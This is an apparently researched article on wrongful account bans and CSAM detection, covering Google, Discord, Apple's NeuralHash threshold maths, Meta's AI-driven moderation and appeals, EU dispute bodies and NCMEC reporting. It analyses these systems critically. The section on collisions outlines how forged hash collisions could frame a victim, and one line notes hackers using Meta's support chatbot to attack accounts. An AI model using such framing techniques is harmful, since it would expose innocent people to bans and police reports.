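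The source of the images could have cleared Russo. He told Google where they came from on the day of the suspension, but the company rejected that appeal and a second one. He lost 14 years of email and the Google services that ran his apps, sold advertising in them and hosted his data, so the suspension also reduced his income. He reported the dataset to NCMEC and to the Canadian charity, which got it taken offline. He wrote on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, that it had stayed up for two months after Google flagged his copy.

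Russo also says that Google deleted more than 130,000 of his files, nearly 200 times the number of harmful images in the dataset. He blames a classifier that flags too much. He may be right, but we can't tell from the number alone whether Google judged each file or removed them along with the rest.

Google reinstated the account after 404 Media asked for comment. A spokesperson said that the account had contained CSAM but that "the review should have determined that the user's upload was non-malicious". This means that Google's reviewers are supposed to consider why a person has an image as well as what it shows. By that standard, Google should have restored Mark's and Cassio's accounts in 2021.

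Google's written policy has moved in the same direction. According to its current help page, the company reviews surrounding content and other signals from the account, then may show the user an educational warning, restrict some services or disable the account. It allows two appeals and closes any after that, and Russo had used both before a journalist got in touch.

### The mistaken suspension of November 2026

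Google did admit an error quickly in November 2026, in a case unrelated to CSAM. On November 28 a programmer, Noah Dunnagan, posted a screenshot showing that Google had disabled his account. *Google Admits Viral Account Ban Was a Mistake* (Faisal, 2026) describes the notice, in which Google said it suspected that a bot had created the account and that somebody was using it together with others to break its rules. Google also said it might delete the account from October 2027. Dunnagan had been trying to use Antigravity, Google's AI coding tool, and many developers concluded that they could lose their email by using the company's AI products.

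Millions of people saw the post, and Google restored the account within a day. Sundar Pichai, its chief executive, confirmed that automated security signals had caused the lockout, according to IANS's *Account disabling was mistake, not linked to Gemini and Antigravity* (2026). Google called the suspension "a mistake on our part" and said its systems check for signs that an intruder has taken over an account, and for other abuse. Dunnagan thought he had triggered them by starting a trial after a long period of inactivity. An intruder's use of a dormant account might well look the same.

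As a result, Google is greatly expanding the use of text-message codes, so that more people can unlock a suspended account themselves. This is a good remedy for accounts flagged for hijacking, because the code tests whether the rightful owner is using the account. It would not have helped Mark. Google never doubted that the account was his, and the code might have gone to the phone number Google had just shut off.

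The company also stressed that the suspension was temporary and that it had deleted no data. TechSpot's *Google expands SMS verification after developer gets wrongfully banned* (2026) mentions users who say their files and emails were gone when they got back into suspended accounts, though these claims come only from posts on X.

To reassure developers, Google said that it normally responds to misuse of its Gemini AI model or Antigravity by warning the user first and then disabling only that service. Sharma (2026), in *A Google account ban just went viral*, points out that a false positive from the security systems can still lock someone out of the whole account, and that most people locked out this way have to rely on the appeal form without a viral post to help them.

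## Discord's mistaken bans and Apple's abandoned thirty-match rule

Google's reviewers wrongly confirmed the fathers' photographs as abuse. In 2026, reviewers at Discord, a chat service popular with gamers, correctly found thousands of flagged pictures harmless and cleared the users, but the users stayed banned. The flags came from matching pictures against known abuse material, a method that is supposed to be nearly certain. In 2021, Apple had designed a matching system that would take no action against a user until about thirty photographs had matched. Both companies expected some false matches but differed greatly in what a match could trigger.

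### How a pause became a ban

Discord's systems compare uploads with known harmful material. The company says this matching can produce false positives, so a member of its Trust & Safety team reviews flagged content before the company acts. During the review, the system is supposed to pause the user's uploads. A bug made it ban the account instead, and also stopped it from lifting the ban when staff cleared the user. donn posted the full statement in *Discord bans (then unbans) around 8400 accounts*, on the discussion site Tildes.

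Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug* describes it as hard to imagine that a reviewer would decide a Minecraft inventory deserved a ban. Discord says no reviewer made that decision. If the software had worked as intended, the same false matches would only have made each user wait before uploading again.

Discord said the bug had affected about 8,200 accounts from May 2026 until the week before its statement, and 200 more over the weekend of July 4. Those accounts are a tiny share of its more than 200 million monthly users, but the error rate can't be calculated because Discord didn't say how many pictures it had scanned or how many of its other flags were right.

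The bans came to light when a user called tallcowyt warned on X that Discord was banning people for pictures of square grids. According to Dellinger (2026), in *Discord Goes Ban-Happy, Suspends People for Benign Images*, the user said they were permanently suspended for CSAM over a Minecraft screenshot. Others described losing accounts over chessboards, spreadsheets and game textures. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026) dates Discord's public acknowledgment to July 7.

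That weekend was probably not unusual. Even if the bans began on May 1, 8,200 bans average about 130 a day, so 200 in a weekend was slightly below average. But this time the victims could see what their pictures had in common. Someone banned in May over an unrelated picture had no easy way to find out that thousands of others were in the same position.

Discord could have found the fault much earlier. Its staff had cleared these accounts, so a routine search for accounts that were both cleared and banned should have found them. The company admitted that it "should have caught this sooner" and promised better safeguards. It also said it had unbanned everyone affected, but Windows Central mentions that this was disputed in a community note, a correction that X users can attach to a post.

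### What outsiders guessed about the grids

Discord confirmed that the pictures were harmless and that similarity matching had flagged them. It did not name the hash or explain why these pictures matched. Most explanations in circulation are guesses, and some fit the facts badly.

GMX reports that Stanislav Vishnevskiy, Discord's chief technology officer, said about 200 of the bans were over grid-like images and about 8,000 over "other benign images". Grids account for about one ban in 40. PhotographyTalk's *Discord Wrongly Banned 8,200 Users Over Grid Images* attributes all of them to grids, and states as fact that the brightness pattern of a grid produced a fingerprint close to that of flagged material. This could well be true of the 200, since a regular pattern may give a perceptual hash few distinguishing features. But a harmless grid added by mistake to the list of flagged images would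 have had the same effect, and neither explanation covers the other 8,000 bans.

Another theory, which 楊 (2026) reports in *AI版主出包！Discord坦承審核Bug，大量用戶因無害圖片遭誤封*, came from several users who suspected that Discord's AI had become sensitive to grids because offenders had once used them to disguise illegal pictures. Discord does have a classifier, which it announced in *How We Leverage Machine Learning to Fight Child Sexual Abuse Material* (2023), but its explanation of the bans mentions only matching. Discord also uses PhotoDNA, according to INHOPE's *A word from our Partner Discord*, so PhotoDNA could plausibly have produced these matches, but Discord has not said that it did.

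### Apple's plan

In August 2021 Apple announced that it would check photographs that people upload to iCloud Photos, its online storage service, for known CSAM. Its perceptual hash, NeuralHash, uses a neural network to turn a picture into a code of 96 ones and zeros. Apple did not train the network on abuse images, so NeuralHash, like other perceptual hashes, only recognises copies of known images.

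Apple (2021) described the steps in a security review of the plan. The phone would compare each photograph's code with an encrypted list built into its operating system, then upload the photograph with a "safety voucher", an encrypted packet containing the result and a low-resolution copy. The phone could not read the result, and neither could Apple's servers until the account had enough matches, because each match supplied only part of the key. Apple expected to set this threshold at 30. Phones would also send some fake vouchers so that Apple could not count the matches on an account below the threshold.

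Once an account passed the threshold, the servers could open only the vouchers for the matching photographs. They would check the small copies against the list again with a different perceptual hash. If the copies matched again, a person would look at them, and Apple would disable the account and report the user to NCMEC only if the copies showed CSAM. Discord's bug imposed the sanction before the review, whereas Apple's design would have sanctioned an innocent user only if all three checks failed.

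The threshold would also protect someone whose phone automatically saved a single illegal picture received in a group chat, because Apple would not be alerted. However, an offender with 20 known images would go unnoticed too. In *Apple's CSAM detection technology*, a review written for Apple, the computer vision professor Forsyth (2021) accepts that the system would miss a moderate share of known pictures but expects it to catch almost anyone who stored many of them.

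### Where "one in a trillion" came from

Apple promised that the chance of wrongly flagging a given account would be less than one in a trillion per year. Apple calculated this figure, since nobody could observe an event that rare. If the figure were correct and Apple had 1.5 billion users, the company would wrongly flag about one account every 670 years.

The calculation starts from a test in which Apple compared 100 million ordinary photographs with NCMEC's list and found three false matches. To be safe, Apple assumed a false-match rate of one in a million. It called this a margin of two orders of magnitude, though the assumed rate is only about 33 times the measured one.

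Take a library of 100,000 innocent photographs. At one false match per million, its owner should expect 0.1 false matches. If the errors are independent, meaning that one false match makes another no more likely, the chance of at least k matches is roughly

λᵏ × e^(−λ) ÷ k!

where λ is the expected number, here 0.1, and k! is the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to k. The chance of at least one match is 9.5%, so a system that acted on a single match would flag nearly a tenth of such accounts. The chance of thirty is about 3 in 10⁶³.

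For this library, a threshold of eight matches would have kept the chance of a false flag below one in a trillion. Apple needed thirty because it assumed that every library was larger than the largest real one. Educated Guesswork's *More on Apple's Client-side CSAM Scanning* points out that the assumed size can be calculated from the threshold. The formula above gives about 5.8 million photographs.

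The thirty-match rule can work even if the estimated error rate is badly wrong. In Roboflow's *neuralhash collisions* (2021), the software developer Brad Dwyer searched 1.43 million pictures from the ImageNet research collection for different pictures with the same NeuralHash code. He found two pairs, a nail with a ski and a hatchet with a worm. Dwyer gives the rate as 2 in 2 trillion pairs, but he counts every pair twice, so the correct rate is 2 in about 1 trillion. At that rate, about one photograph in 42,000 would falsely match a list of 12 million hashes, the size of NCMEC's today. This is 24 times Apple's cautious assumption. The owner of 100,000 photographs would then expect two or three false matches, but the chance of thirty would still be below 1 in 10²².

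### When false matches come in groups

All of this assumes that the errors are independent, but people's photographs are not. Sarah Jamie Lewis, a privacy researcher quoted in *NeuralHash Implementation and Collision* (2021), raised the problem of burst shots, the rapid series a phone takes when somebody holds down the button. Apple's system removed duplicates, but the frames of a burst are different photographs of the same scene. If one happens to resemble a picture on the list, the others may too.

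In the extreme case, the 100,000 photographs consist of 3,333 bursts of 30, and the frames of a burst either all match or all fail to match. Each photograph still has a one-in-a-million chance of a false match. The chance for the account is very different:

| Matches required | Independent errors | Errors in groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 11 | 1 in 300 |
| 2 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 300 |
| 5 | 1 in 13 million | 1 in 300 |
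| 8 | 1 in 4 trillion | 1 in 300 |
| 30 | 1 in 3 × 10⁶² | 1 in 300 |

When errors come in groups of 30, raising the threshold from one to thirty does not reduce the risk. Real libraries are much less prone to this, because most photographs are not part of a long burst and small differences between frames will often change the code. But if only one photograph in 1,000 belonged to a burst of this kind, the chance of wrongly flagging an account would still be about 1 in 300,000, more than three million times what Apple promised. Apple's safety margins allowed for the error rate and the size of the library, but not for errors that occur together.

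Discord's grids are a real example of such a group. A chess teacher may post dozens of boards, and a Minecraft player may post an inventory screen every evening. If one of these pictures matches, the next probably will too, for the same reason. A thirty-match rule would probably have spared people who had posted a single picture that matched by mistake, but it would have protected the chess teacher much less. *The problem with perceptual hashes* gives an example from ordinary photography, in which a search for one picture found another with quite different content but the same beige background and dark accents at the top right. A photographer who shoots everything against one backdrop could trigger that error many times.

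Faces also seem to cause false matches. In *Breaking Widely Deployed Perceptual Hash Functions*, Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel compared 202,599 unaltered photographs of celebrities' faces. NeuralHash produced 12 collisions, in which clearly different pictures got the same code. That is about 300 times Dwyer's rate per pair of pictures. Heavy blurring raised the number to 270, while an equally large set of photographs without people produced none. Apple told the researchers that it had reproduced all of their results.

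Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel also tested PhotoDNA and found one wrong match at a cut-off of 150 and 32 at a cut-off of 175. Steinebach had recommended cut-offs in this range, so his test on pictures of cheerleaders was evidently too small. They conclude that PhotoDNA's error rate is many orders of magnitude higher than the claimed 1 in 50 billion. That seems too harsh, because they count the share of pictures that collide with any of some 200,000 others. One wrong match at a cut-off of 150 is about 1 in 20 billion pairs, which is close to the claimed rate if that rate refers to single comparisons. They trace the claim to a 2019 report by Hany Farid, which gives no derivation for it.

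Celebrity portraits are mostly frontal and resemble one another more than ordinary photographs do, and the researchers had no access to real CSAM for testing. Their exact rates may not apply to the photos on a family's phone. But the large difference between faces and other subjects is another reason to distrust a single average rate for all users.

Someone who is not an abuser can also trigger many correct matches at once. Mark Russo, the developer whom Google suspended over a research dataset, had unpacked nearly 680 known or suspected harmful images together. If at least thirty were on the list, uploading the same files to iCloud Photos would have reached Apple's threshold, and the second hash and the reviewer would have confirmed the matches.

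### Collisions made on purpose

On August 18, 2021, less than two weeks after Apple's announcement, a programmer using the name AsuharietYgvar published a reconstruction of NeuralHash. NeuralHash's code was already on people's phones in iOS 14.3, according to Schneier on Security's *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (2021). Within hours, somebody had made two different pictures with the same hash. A website later displayed pictures of kittens that all had the same hash as a picture of a dog.

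Educated Guesswork's *What does the NeuralHash collision mean?* explains why it is fairly easy to give a harmless picture the same NeuralHash code as another picture. Similar pictures have similar codes, so an attacker can make small changes to the harmless picture, keep those that bring its code closer to the target, and repeat until the codes match. To frame somebody, the attacker needs the code of a picture on Apple's list of known abuse images. Apple encrypted the list, but anyone who has a known abuse image can run NeuralHash on it to get its code.

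The attacker would then make more than thirty such pictures and get them into the victim's iCloud library. The one-in-a-million rate gives no protection against this attack because it covers only accidental matches, and forging more pictures doesn't get harder after the first.

Apple replied that the published code was not the final version and that its second hash would catch forgeries before a reviewer saw them. This helps only if the second hash makes different mistakes from the first. Educated Guesswork adds that the second hash has to stay secret, or an attacker could build pictures that fool both. Apple could keep it on its own servers and replace it if it leaked, which is an advantage over code on every iPhone. But Apple published no figures on how often the two hashes made the same mistake.

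After that, the attack would have to get past a human reviewer, who would see a picture of a kitten. Educated Guesswork concludes that the collisions changed little, because human review would probably prevent most false reports to the police unless the number of cases became huge. That argument is persuasive for a single victim, but an attacker who spread forgeries widely could still overload the reviewers, leaving them less time for each account.

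People who want to get someone else banned may use real abuse images instead of forgeries. 404 Media's *Criminals Are Weaponizing Child Abuse Imagery to Ban Discord Servers* reports that members of hacking and fraud groups upload such images to their rivals' Discord servers to get them shut down. Because the images are real, Discord has to find out who uploaded them.

### The objections that ended the plan

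Most of Apple's critics worried more about what governments might do with the system than about false positives. MacRumors' *Apple Outlines Security and Privacy of CSAM Detection System in New Document* (2021) describes fears among some security researchers and the EFF that the system could become a tool of mass surveillance. Because a hash list can include any image, the system could be used to search phones for political leaflets as easily as for abuse images.

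Apple answered that it would use only hashes that at least two child safety organisations under different governments had submitted independently, and that it would let auditors check how it had built the list. It would refuse any request to add other material. Its reviewers would also recognise any leaflet that was flagged and report nobody. Educated Guesswork still objected that two governments could agree to add each other's pictures, and that the system could easily be extended to photographs that people never upload. Jonathan Mayer, who had co-written a peer-reviewed paper on how to build a similar system, rejected the suggestion that critics had misunderstood Apple's, saying "we understand exactly how it works".

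According to *A (late) Layman’s Overview of the Technology Behind Apple’s CSAM Detection*, Apple postponed the plan in September 2021 and later scrapped it. Apple dropped it in December 2022, before applying the thirty-match rule to any real account. NeuralHash is still on Apple's devices. Leblanc-Albarel and Preneel found what appears to be a new version on Macs from early 2024, with very similar error rates, and Apple has not said what it is for.

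## Meta's account bans of 2025 and 2026 and the appeals against them

Apple planned to act on an account only after about thirty photographs had matched, but Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, can permanently disable an account after one violation that it considers severe enough. Meta gives posting child sexual exploitation content as an example, according to *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation. From the spring of 2025, people in several countries reported that Meta had banned them under this rule although they had posted no such content.

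Meta's "child sexual exploitation" label covers more than CSAM. *Family regains Facebook, Instagram accounts after mistaken suspension* (Pradelli and Mettendorf, 2025) reports that Meta accused a Pennsylvania family of "sharing, chatting, or planning something sexual with a child". Someone banned under this label can't tell whether a picture, a comment or a private message triggered the ban.

### Three bans for child sexual exploitation

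Madison Archer, an Australian beautician, had spent nine years building an Instagram account for her business. In June 2025 she posted a video of herself with her daughter, and Meta permanently disabled the account. She appealed within minutes, but Meta rejected the appeal. SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026), which draws on a report by ABC News in Australia, says Meta restored the account only after the broadcaster contacted the company. Meta then apologised and told her it had made a mistake.

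The BBC's *Angry, confused and worried about police* describes a 21-year-old woman in Texas it calls Lucia. Meta suspended her Instagram account for just over two weeks and never told her which post had prompted the suspension. She suspected a picture of herself and a friend, also 21, in bikini tops, because she thinks they look a little younger in it. She appealed, and Meta restored the account without explanation about seven hours after the BBC raised her case with Meta's press office. Her guess is plausible because age is hard to judge from a photograph, but nobody outside Meta can check it.

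Meta banned a former teacher in London, whom the BBC calls Ryan, in May 2025. His appeals took a month. The BBC understands that a human moderator reviewed the case in June and also decided he had broken the rule. At the end of July, Meta restored the account and told him he had done nothing wrong. Hours after the BBC asked about his experience, Meta banned him again on Instagram and, for the first time, on Facebook. His Facebook account returned two days later, but he remained locked out of Instagram. He worried that the police would come to his door, a reasonable fear because Meta reports suspected child exploitation to NCMEC.

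Many of those affected blame artificial intelligence and ask for a human to review their case. A human apparently did review Ryan's case, and upheld the mistaken decision. The BBC doesn't say what the moderator could see. If the moderator saw only the material the system had flagged, they were in the same position as the Google reviewer who looked at Mark's photographs without seeing his messages to the doctor.

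### Notices and appeals

The notices usually named a rule but no post. Meta told a paediatric nurse in California that her account, or activity on it, broke its "community standards on child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity", according to ABC7's *Locked out of Instagram?*. TechCrunch (2026) heard from a public relations professional whom Meta had banned under the same rule without citing any content. The person had posted nothing new for weeks before the ban. It is hard to write a useful appeal against an accusation like this, harder than it was for Mark, who knew which pictures he had taken that week.

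In March 2026 Meta announced that more capable AI systems would take over much of its moderation. Notebookcheck's *Instagram* reports that Meta promised people would still lead the most critical decisions, such as appeals against account bans. That month Meta flagged the accounts of Camille Hanson, who teaches English online with her husband and had nearly a million followers. It said the accounts had broken its rules on fraud and deception but did not identify a post. She appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and said she could not request another review.

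In September 2026 Meta shut down the 20-year-old Facebook account and the Instagram accounts of Jasmine Ault, a marketing consultant in Toronto. Within minutes of appealing, she learned that her case was closed and that she could not appeal again. She then paid US$14.99 for Meta Verified, a subscription for which Meta promises better support, and reached a chatbot that closed her ticket. The speed of the refusal suggests that no person read her appeal, though Meta has not said so. Slower refusals may also be automated.

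### How many of the bans were wrong

More than 500 people had contacted the BBC by August 2025. A petition accusing Meta of wrongful bans gathered more than 25,000 signatures in its first weeks, according to the BBC's *'There is a problem'*. It had over 36,000 by August and more than 60,000 by July 2026.

None of these numbers measures how many accounts Meta banned by mistake. Anyone can sign a petition, including sympathisers and people whom Meta banned for good reason. But many people who lose an account by mistake never hear of the petition, and those accused of child exploitation have a strong reason to keep quiet.

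The BBC's *Meta admits wrongly suspending Facebook Groups but denies wider problem* reports that Meta admitted in June 2025 that a "technical error" had led it to suspend some groups wrongly, but denied a wider problem. Meta told WRTV, an American television station, that it had not seen a significant increase in incorrect enforcement. That may be true, but Meta could have been wrongly banning thousands of people a month for years without any increase. A company that learns of its errors mainly from successful appeals would also miss an increase if the appeals were failing.

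Meta's reversals after press enquiries don't show how often its bans were wrong. WRTV asked about a teacher banned for child exploitation, and within hours Meta restored her accounts and said it had removed them incorrectly. This proves an error in her case, but journalists pick people whose stories hold up, so a high rate of reversals among them is weak evidence about everyone else. The reversals do show that a failed appeal doesn't confirm that a ban was right, because Archer and Ryan had both appealed and lost before Meta admitted it was wrong.

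Meta bans so many accounts that the complaints are consistent with almost any error rate. Meta says it removed 4 million accounts worldwide in a year for child exploitation, according to The Wire. If one in 1,000 of those bans was wrong, Meta falsely labelled 4,000 people. An error rate of one in 100 would mean 40,000 people, and one in 20 would mean 200,000. We can't determine the actual rate from 60,000 signatures, many of which are about other kinds of ban.

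Meta does publish an error rate for the posts it removes. Its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025) reports precision of more than 90% on Facebook and more than 87% on Instagram, so up to one removed post in eight on Instagram was a mistake. It also says that Meta wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. With hundreds of billions of posts a quarter, that could still mean hundreds of millions of errors. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) adds that a bug more than doubled the number of false positives for "a very brief period" at the end of 2025.

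These figures don't apply to account bans. If errors are independent, an account that Meta disables after many separate violations is less likely to be innocent than a single removed post is to be harmless, which is why Apple wanted thirty matches. A ban after one violation lacks that safeguard. Meta may well require more certainty before imposing such a ban, but it hasn't published how often these bans are correct.

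An independent audit would show what share of Meta's bans are wrong. The auditor would draw a random sample of bans under each rule, and reviewers would judge each case again using the whole account, its login records and the owner's explanation. The sample wouldn't have to be huge. If 50 of 1,000 randomly chosen child exploitation bans were wrong, the true share would very probably lie between about 3.7% and 6.5%. Multiplying that share by the number of bans would give the number of people affected. Because some of the material is illegal to possess, an authority or child protection body with permission to view it would have to take part. That is an obstacle for journalists and academics, but not for Meta, which already measures precision for posts.

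### What Meta told the New York Times

In July 2026, The New York Times' *What Happened When Meta Used A.I. to Ban Accounts* (2026) reported on Hanson and several others. According to The Next Web's *Meta’s AI is deleting accounts* (2026), Meta spokesman Daniel Roberts replied that the company's new tools catch 10% more violations than human moderators do, with 13% fewer mistakes. He said older tools had banned all five accounts the Times had asked about.

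If "mistakes" means false positives, this is a better kind of claim than most in this field because it covers both kinds of error. A stricter threshold alone couldn't produce such a result, so it would mean that the new tools separate good posts from bad ones better than Meta's staff do.

The improvement is modest, though, and Meta gave no baseline for it. Suppose human reviewers remove 1,000 posts, 900 of them correctly, which is close to Meta's published precision. Tools that catch 10% more violations and make 13% fewer mistakes would remove 990 posts correctly and 87 wrongly. About one removal in 12 would still be wrong, compared with one in 10 before. If such errors can lead to account bans, most of the problem would remain.

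Roberts's figures are also averages over unspecified kinds of decisions. In an earlier test, Meta found that large language models (the kind of AI behind chatbots) were better than its existing systems at spotting fake celebrity accounts, which scammers often use. The average could improve mostly because of tasks like that, even if child exploitation bans became no more accurate. The figures also use human staff as the comparison, but older automated tools banned the five accounts the newspaper covered. The reply includes no error rate for those tools, which were evidently still banning people in March 2026, when Hanson lost her accounts.

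Hanson and the others complained most about the appeal. Roberts's figures, at least as The Next Web reports them, don't show whether the new tools detect their own or the older tools' mistakes when a user objects. This will matter more as people do less of the moderation. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that language models have already replaced half of all requests for human review and are to handle nine in ten moderation tasks for some types of content by the end of the year.

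### Hijacked and linked accounts

Athenia Rodney has run JuneteenthNY, a group that commemorates the end of slavery in the United States, for 17 years. Hackers seized her accounts, according to The Next Web, and Meta deleted them over alleged child exploitation material. She sent Meta identity documents, complained to the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer protection agency, and messaged Meta employees on LinkedIn, but nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

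When an intruder posts illegal material, the system correctly identifies the material but wrongly blames the account's owner. Meta holds much of the evidence that could clear the owner, such as a login from a new device or country, a changed password or phone number, or a sudden change in what the account posts. It can't believe everyone who blames a hacker, since real offenders would say the same, but it could freeze the account and check these records before deciding on a permanent ban.

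Ault suspects that something similar happened to her. She found a record of suspicious login attempts shortly before the ban, and Meta's records linked her phone number to somebody in India. SmarterArticles describes this as her suspicion, not a finding, but hijacking is common enough to deserve a routine check. In May 2026, hackers used Meta's own customer service chatbot to attack 34,000 Instagram accounts.

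A mistaken ban can also spread to other accounts. The Pennsylvania mother had linked her account to her daughter's through parental controls, and Meta locked out both. In Berlin, the journalist Fran Soza Martínez lost the Instagram pages of a podcast and of a business that lends equipment to artists because Meta had disabled the Facebook account connected to them. Banning linked accounts makes sense against offenders, who often keep several, but it does more harm when the original flag is wrong.

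### The Oversight Board's decision

The Oversight Board has taken cases about individual posts since 2020. It cannot hear appeals from people whose accounts Meta has disabled, although many of them have complained to it. In January 2026 it accepted its first case about a permanent ban, which Meta had referred, and published its decision on June 4.

The case concerned an Instagram user with more than 70,000 followers who had twice posted a picture of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board found that the posts were credible threats to shoot her and upheld the ban, so this was not a false positive. It also found that Meta had failed to review the posts promptly.

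Meta acted only after the journalist complained to employees she knew. People Meta had wrongly banned often got their accounts back through a reporter, so in both cases fixing the error depended on having the right contacts.

More than 750 public comments met the Board's terms for submission. Many came from people who said Meta had banned them for child exploitation content although they had never posted anything like it. Others said strangers had taken over their accounts. The Board did not investigate these claims, but they shaped its concerns about due process.

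Meta can permanently ban an account in two ways. Under the "one and done" route, a single grave violation is enough. Otherwise, Meta counts strikes, which expire after a year, and disables the account when they reach a threshold. The Board found Meta's public explanations confusing and in places contradictory. For example, one page says a 30-day restriction may follow five strikes, while another says ten. Instagram also has few penalties between a warning and a ban. Meta doesn't temporarily suspend Instagram accounts for breaking its rules. It only stops them from broadcasting live, which users with 1,000 followers or fewer already can't do. The Board suggests a read-only period, during which a user could not post, and a long but temporary suspension for some grave violations.

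The Board says that running a decision through "the same automated process" again, with the same inputs, is not an effective review. It says users should be able to explain themselves in writing, and human reviewers should have priority in judging borderline cases. This is sound, but Ryan's case suggests that the user's written explanation matters as much as human review.

The Board also wants platforms to publish how many accounts they disable under each rule and how many of those they refer to the police. A company could publish everything the Board asks for without disclosing what share of its bans were wrong.

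Because the case was a pilot, the Board issued principles rather than formal recommendations. Meta said it would respond in two months, according to Poynter's *A hyperlocal news page falls victim to Facebook’s AI* (2026). In late October, *Metas Willkür unterworfen* (Ströbele Romero, 2026) still reported bans in Germany for which Meta gave only vague reasons. Ströbele Romero asked Meta whether it guarantees human oversight of appeals, and Meta did not answer.

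### What European law gives a banned user

The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires them to give a banned user clear and specific reasons and to offer an internal appeal, which they may not decide by automated means alone. Meta says its notices comply. Germany's regulator received more than 2,000 complaints in 2025, and Notebookcheck reports that the most common was that platforms restricted accounts, content or services without properly explaining why.

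A user who loses the internal appeal can go to court or, at little or no cost, to an independent dispute body. Eder, Russo and colleagues count nine such bodies in *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*. Platforms must deal with them in good faith but need not follow their decisions. User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin where Eder and Russo work, reports that cases ended in line with its recommendations almost 90% of the time at TikTok and about 13% of the time at Meta.

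Appeals Centre Europe, a dispute resolution body, asks the platform for the last post that led to a ban. According to its *Transparency Report* (2026), Meta supplied this content in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes about Facebook and Instagram bans. If the platform sends nothing within 30 days, the body may decide for the user by default, but it can't determine whether the ban was justified, and the platform can ignore the decision.

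Some of the people with the most to lose can't use this route. Appeals Centre Europe doesn't accept disputes about CSAM or hacked accounts, so it would have excluded Rodney's case on both grounds. Eder and colleagues report that Hungary's dispute body also rejected cases in which a suspension followed a hack.

### Why overturn rates don't measure error

Published overturn rates vary widely. *Two Years of the Digital Services Act* (Pingen, 2026) reports that platforms reversed about 30% of the 165 million moderation decisions that users contested internally. Appeals Centre Europe overturned 35% of the account bans it could review. User Rights found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings, including cases that users won because the platform sent no information, and in 72.1% of the cases it reviewed on substance.

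It would be a mistake to conclude that a third of all bans are wrong, or three quarters. People who know they are innocent have more reason to appeal than people who know they are not, which pushes the overturn rate above the true error rate. A poor appeals process pushes it the other way. The table compares two invented platforms that each ban a million accounts:

| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
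| Wrong bans | 20,000 (2%) | 200,000 (20%) |
| Wrongly banned users who appeal | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Rightly banned users who appeal | 29,400 | 240,000 |
| Wrong bans corrected on appeal | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Share of appeals that succeed | 25% | 1.5% |

Platform B makes ten times as many mistakes, but its overturn rate looks far better because its appeals rarely correct them. The appeal counts Meta reports to the EU for its CSAM scanning can mislead in the same way.

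The 35% figure also covers only about 1% of the requests Appeals Centre Europe received to review account suspensions. Of more than 14,000 requests, it found just over 5,000 eligible, and it obtained the content and reached a decision in fewer than 150. The report doesn't establish how platforms choose which content to send. The figure may be about right for the eligible disputes if platforms send whatever they can find, but it is too low if they mostly send the posts they are confident about.

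The number of successful appeals is more useful than the percentage because, if the reversals are correct, it gives a minimum number of wrongful bans. Appeals Centre Europe can't provide that minimum for bans over CSAM because it doesn't take those cases.

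## What police receive when companies report suspected abuse

A company that bans a user for child sexual exploitation often has to report that user too, so a mistaken ban can also bring an innocent person to the attention of the police. Police have to decide whether each report describes an offence, and some forces publish the results. In Germany, about half of the reports describe an offence, though not all the people in those reports are abusers. Many of the other reports are probably not detector errors, although opponents of scanning call them false reports.

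### What the 21 million reports count

The CyberTipline has handled more than 226 million reports since it opened in 1998, including 21.3 million in 2025, according to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026). These totals don't show how many offenders, children or pictures were involved, because one user can be the subject of many reports and many reports can concern the same picture. Images of one child, for example, have turned up more than 1.4 million times over 20 years. Companies attached 61.8 million files to their 2025 reports, and only 28% of the videos were unique.

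The total is also hard to compare with the 29.3 million reports of 2021, because NCMEC has since let companies bundle duplicate reports about a single viral item.

Some reports give the police nobody to investigate. More than 1.1 million reports in 2025, about one in 19, came from Amazon AI Services, which had detected possible CSAM in collections of data for training AI models. These reports contained no usable information about an offender or a victim, so they were useless as tips even if the detections were correct. More than 10% of all company reports lacked the information NCMEC needed to work out where the offence had happened. For some companies, including Zoom, xAI, the dating app Grindr and the chatbot company Character Technologies, more than half of their reports lacked it. NCMEC says that Amazon AI Services, Grindr and xAI improved considerably in early 2026.

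NCMEC says it classed more than 18.8 million reports as referrals and more than 4.5 million as informational. The two totals add up to two million more reports than it received. NCMEC doesn't explain the difference, but it may count a report again when the report goes to a second agency. Neither label measures error. A referral has enough detail for police to act on, but a detailed report can still be wrong, as the reports about the two fathers in San Francisco and Houston were.

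### Why weak reports reach the police

The REPORT Act, which became law in May 2024, extended the duty to report beyond CSAM to online enticement and child sex trafficking. It also raised the maximum fine for a first failure to report from $150,000 to $850,000 for the largest platforms and $600,000 for others. A repeated failure can cost a large platform $1 million.

The fines apply only to a company that fails to report "knowingly and willfully", so a company that honestly judges a picture to be harmless should not have to pay one. The fines therefore encourage over-reporting less than their size suggests. But the law sets no matching fine for a mistaken report and protects companies from most lawsuits over their reports, so the person reported bears the consequences of a mistake. If a moderator is unsure, reporting has almost no downside for the company, while not reporting carries a small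 risk of a fine and a larger risk of terrible publicity.

Reports of child sex trafficking rose 323% in 2025. NCMEC credits the Act and says the figures are starting to give a more realistic picture of the crime. That is plausible, since companies had no duty to report trafficking before the Act. But the same rise would appear if companies had started reporting every doubtful conversation, and the number of reports is not enough to distinguish the two explanations. Enticement and trafficking are harder to recognise than known abuse images because a program or a moderator has to interpret what people say to each other.

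Federal law requires NCMEC to make every company report, even a weak one, available to a law enforcement agency after reviewing it. NCMEC can add information, label a report as informational and prioritize urgent ones, but the police decide whether to drop a report.

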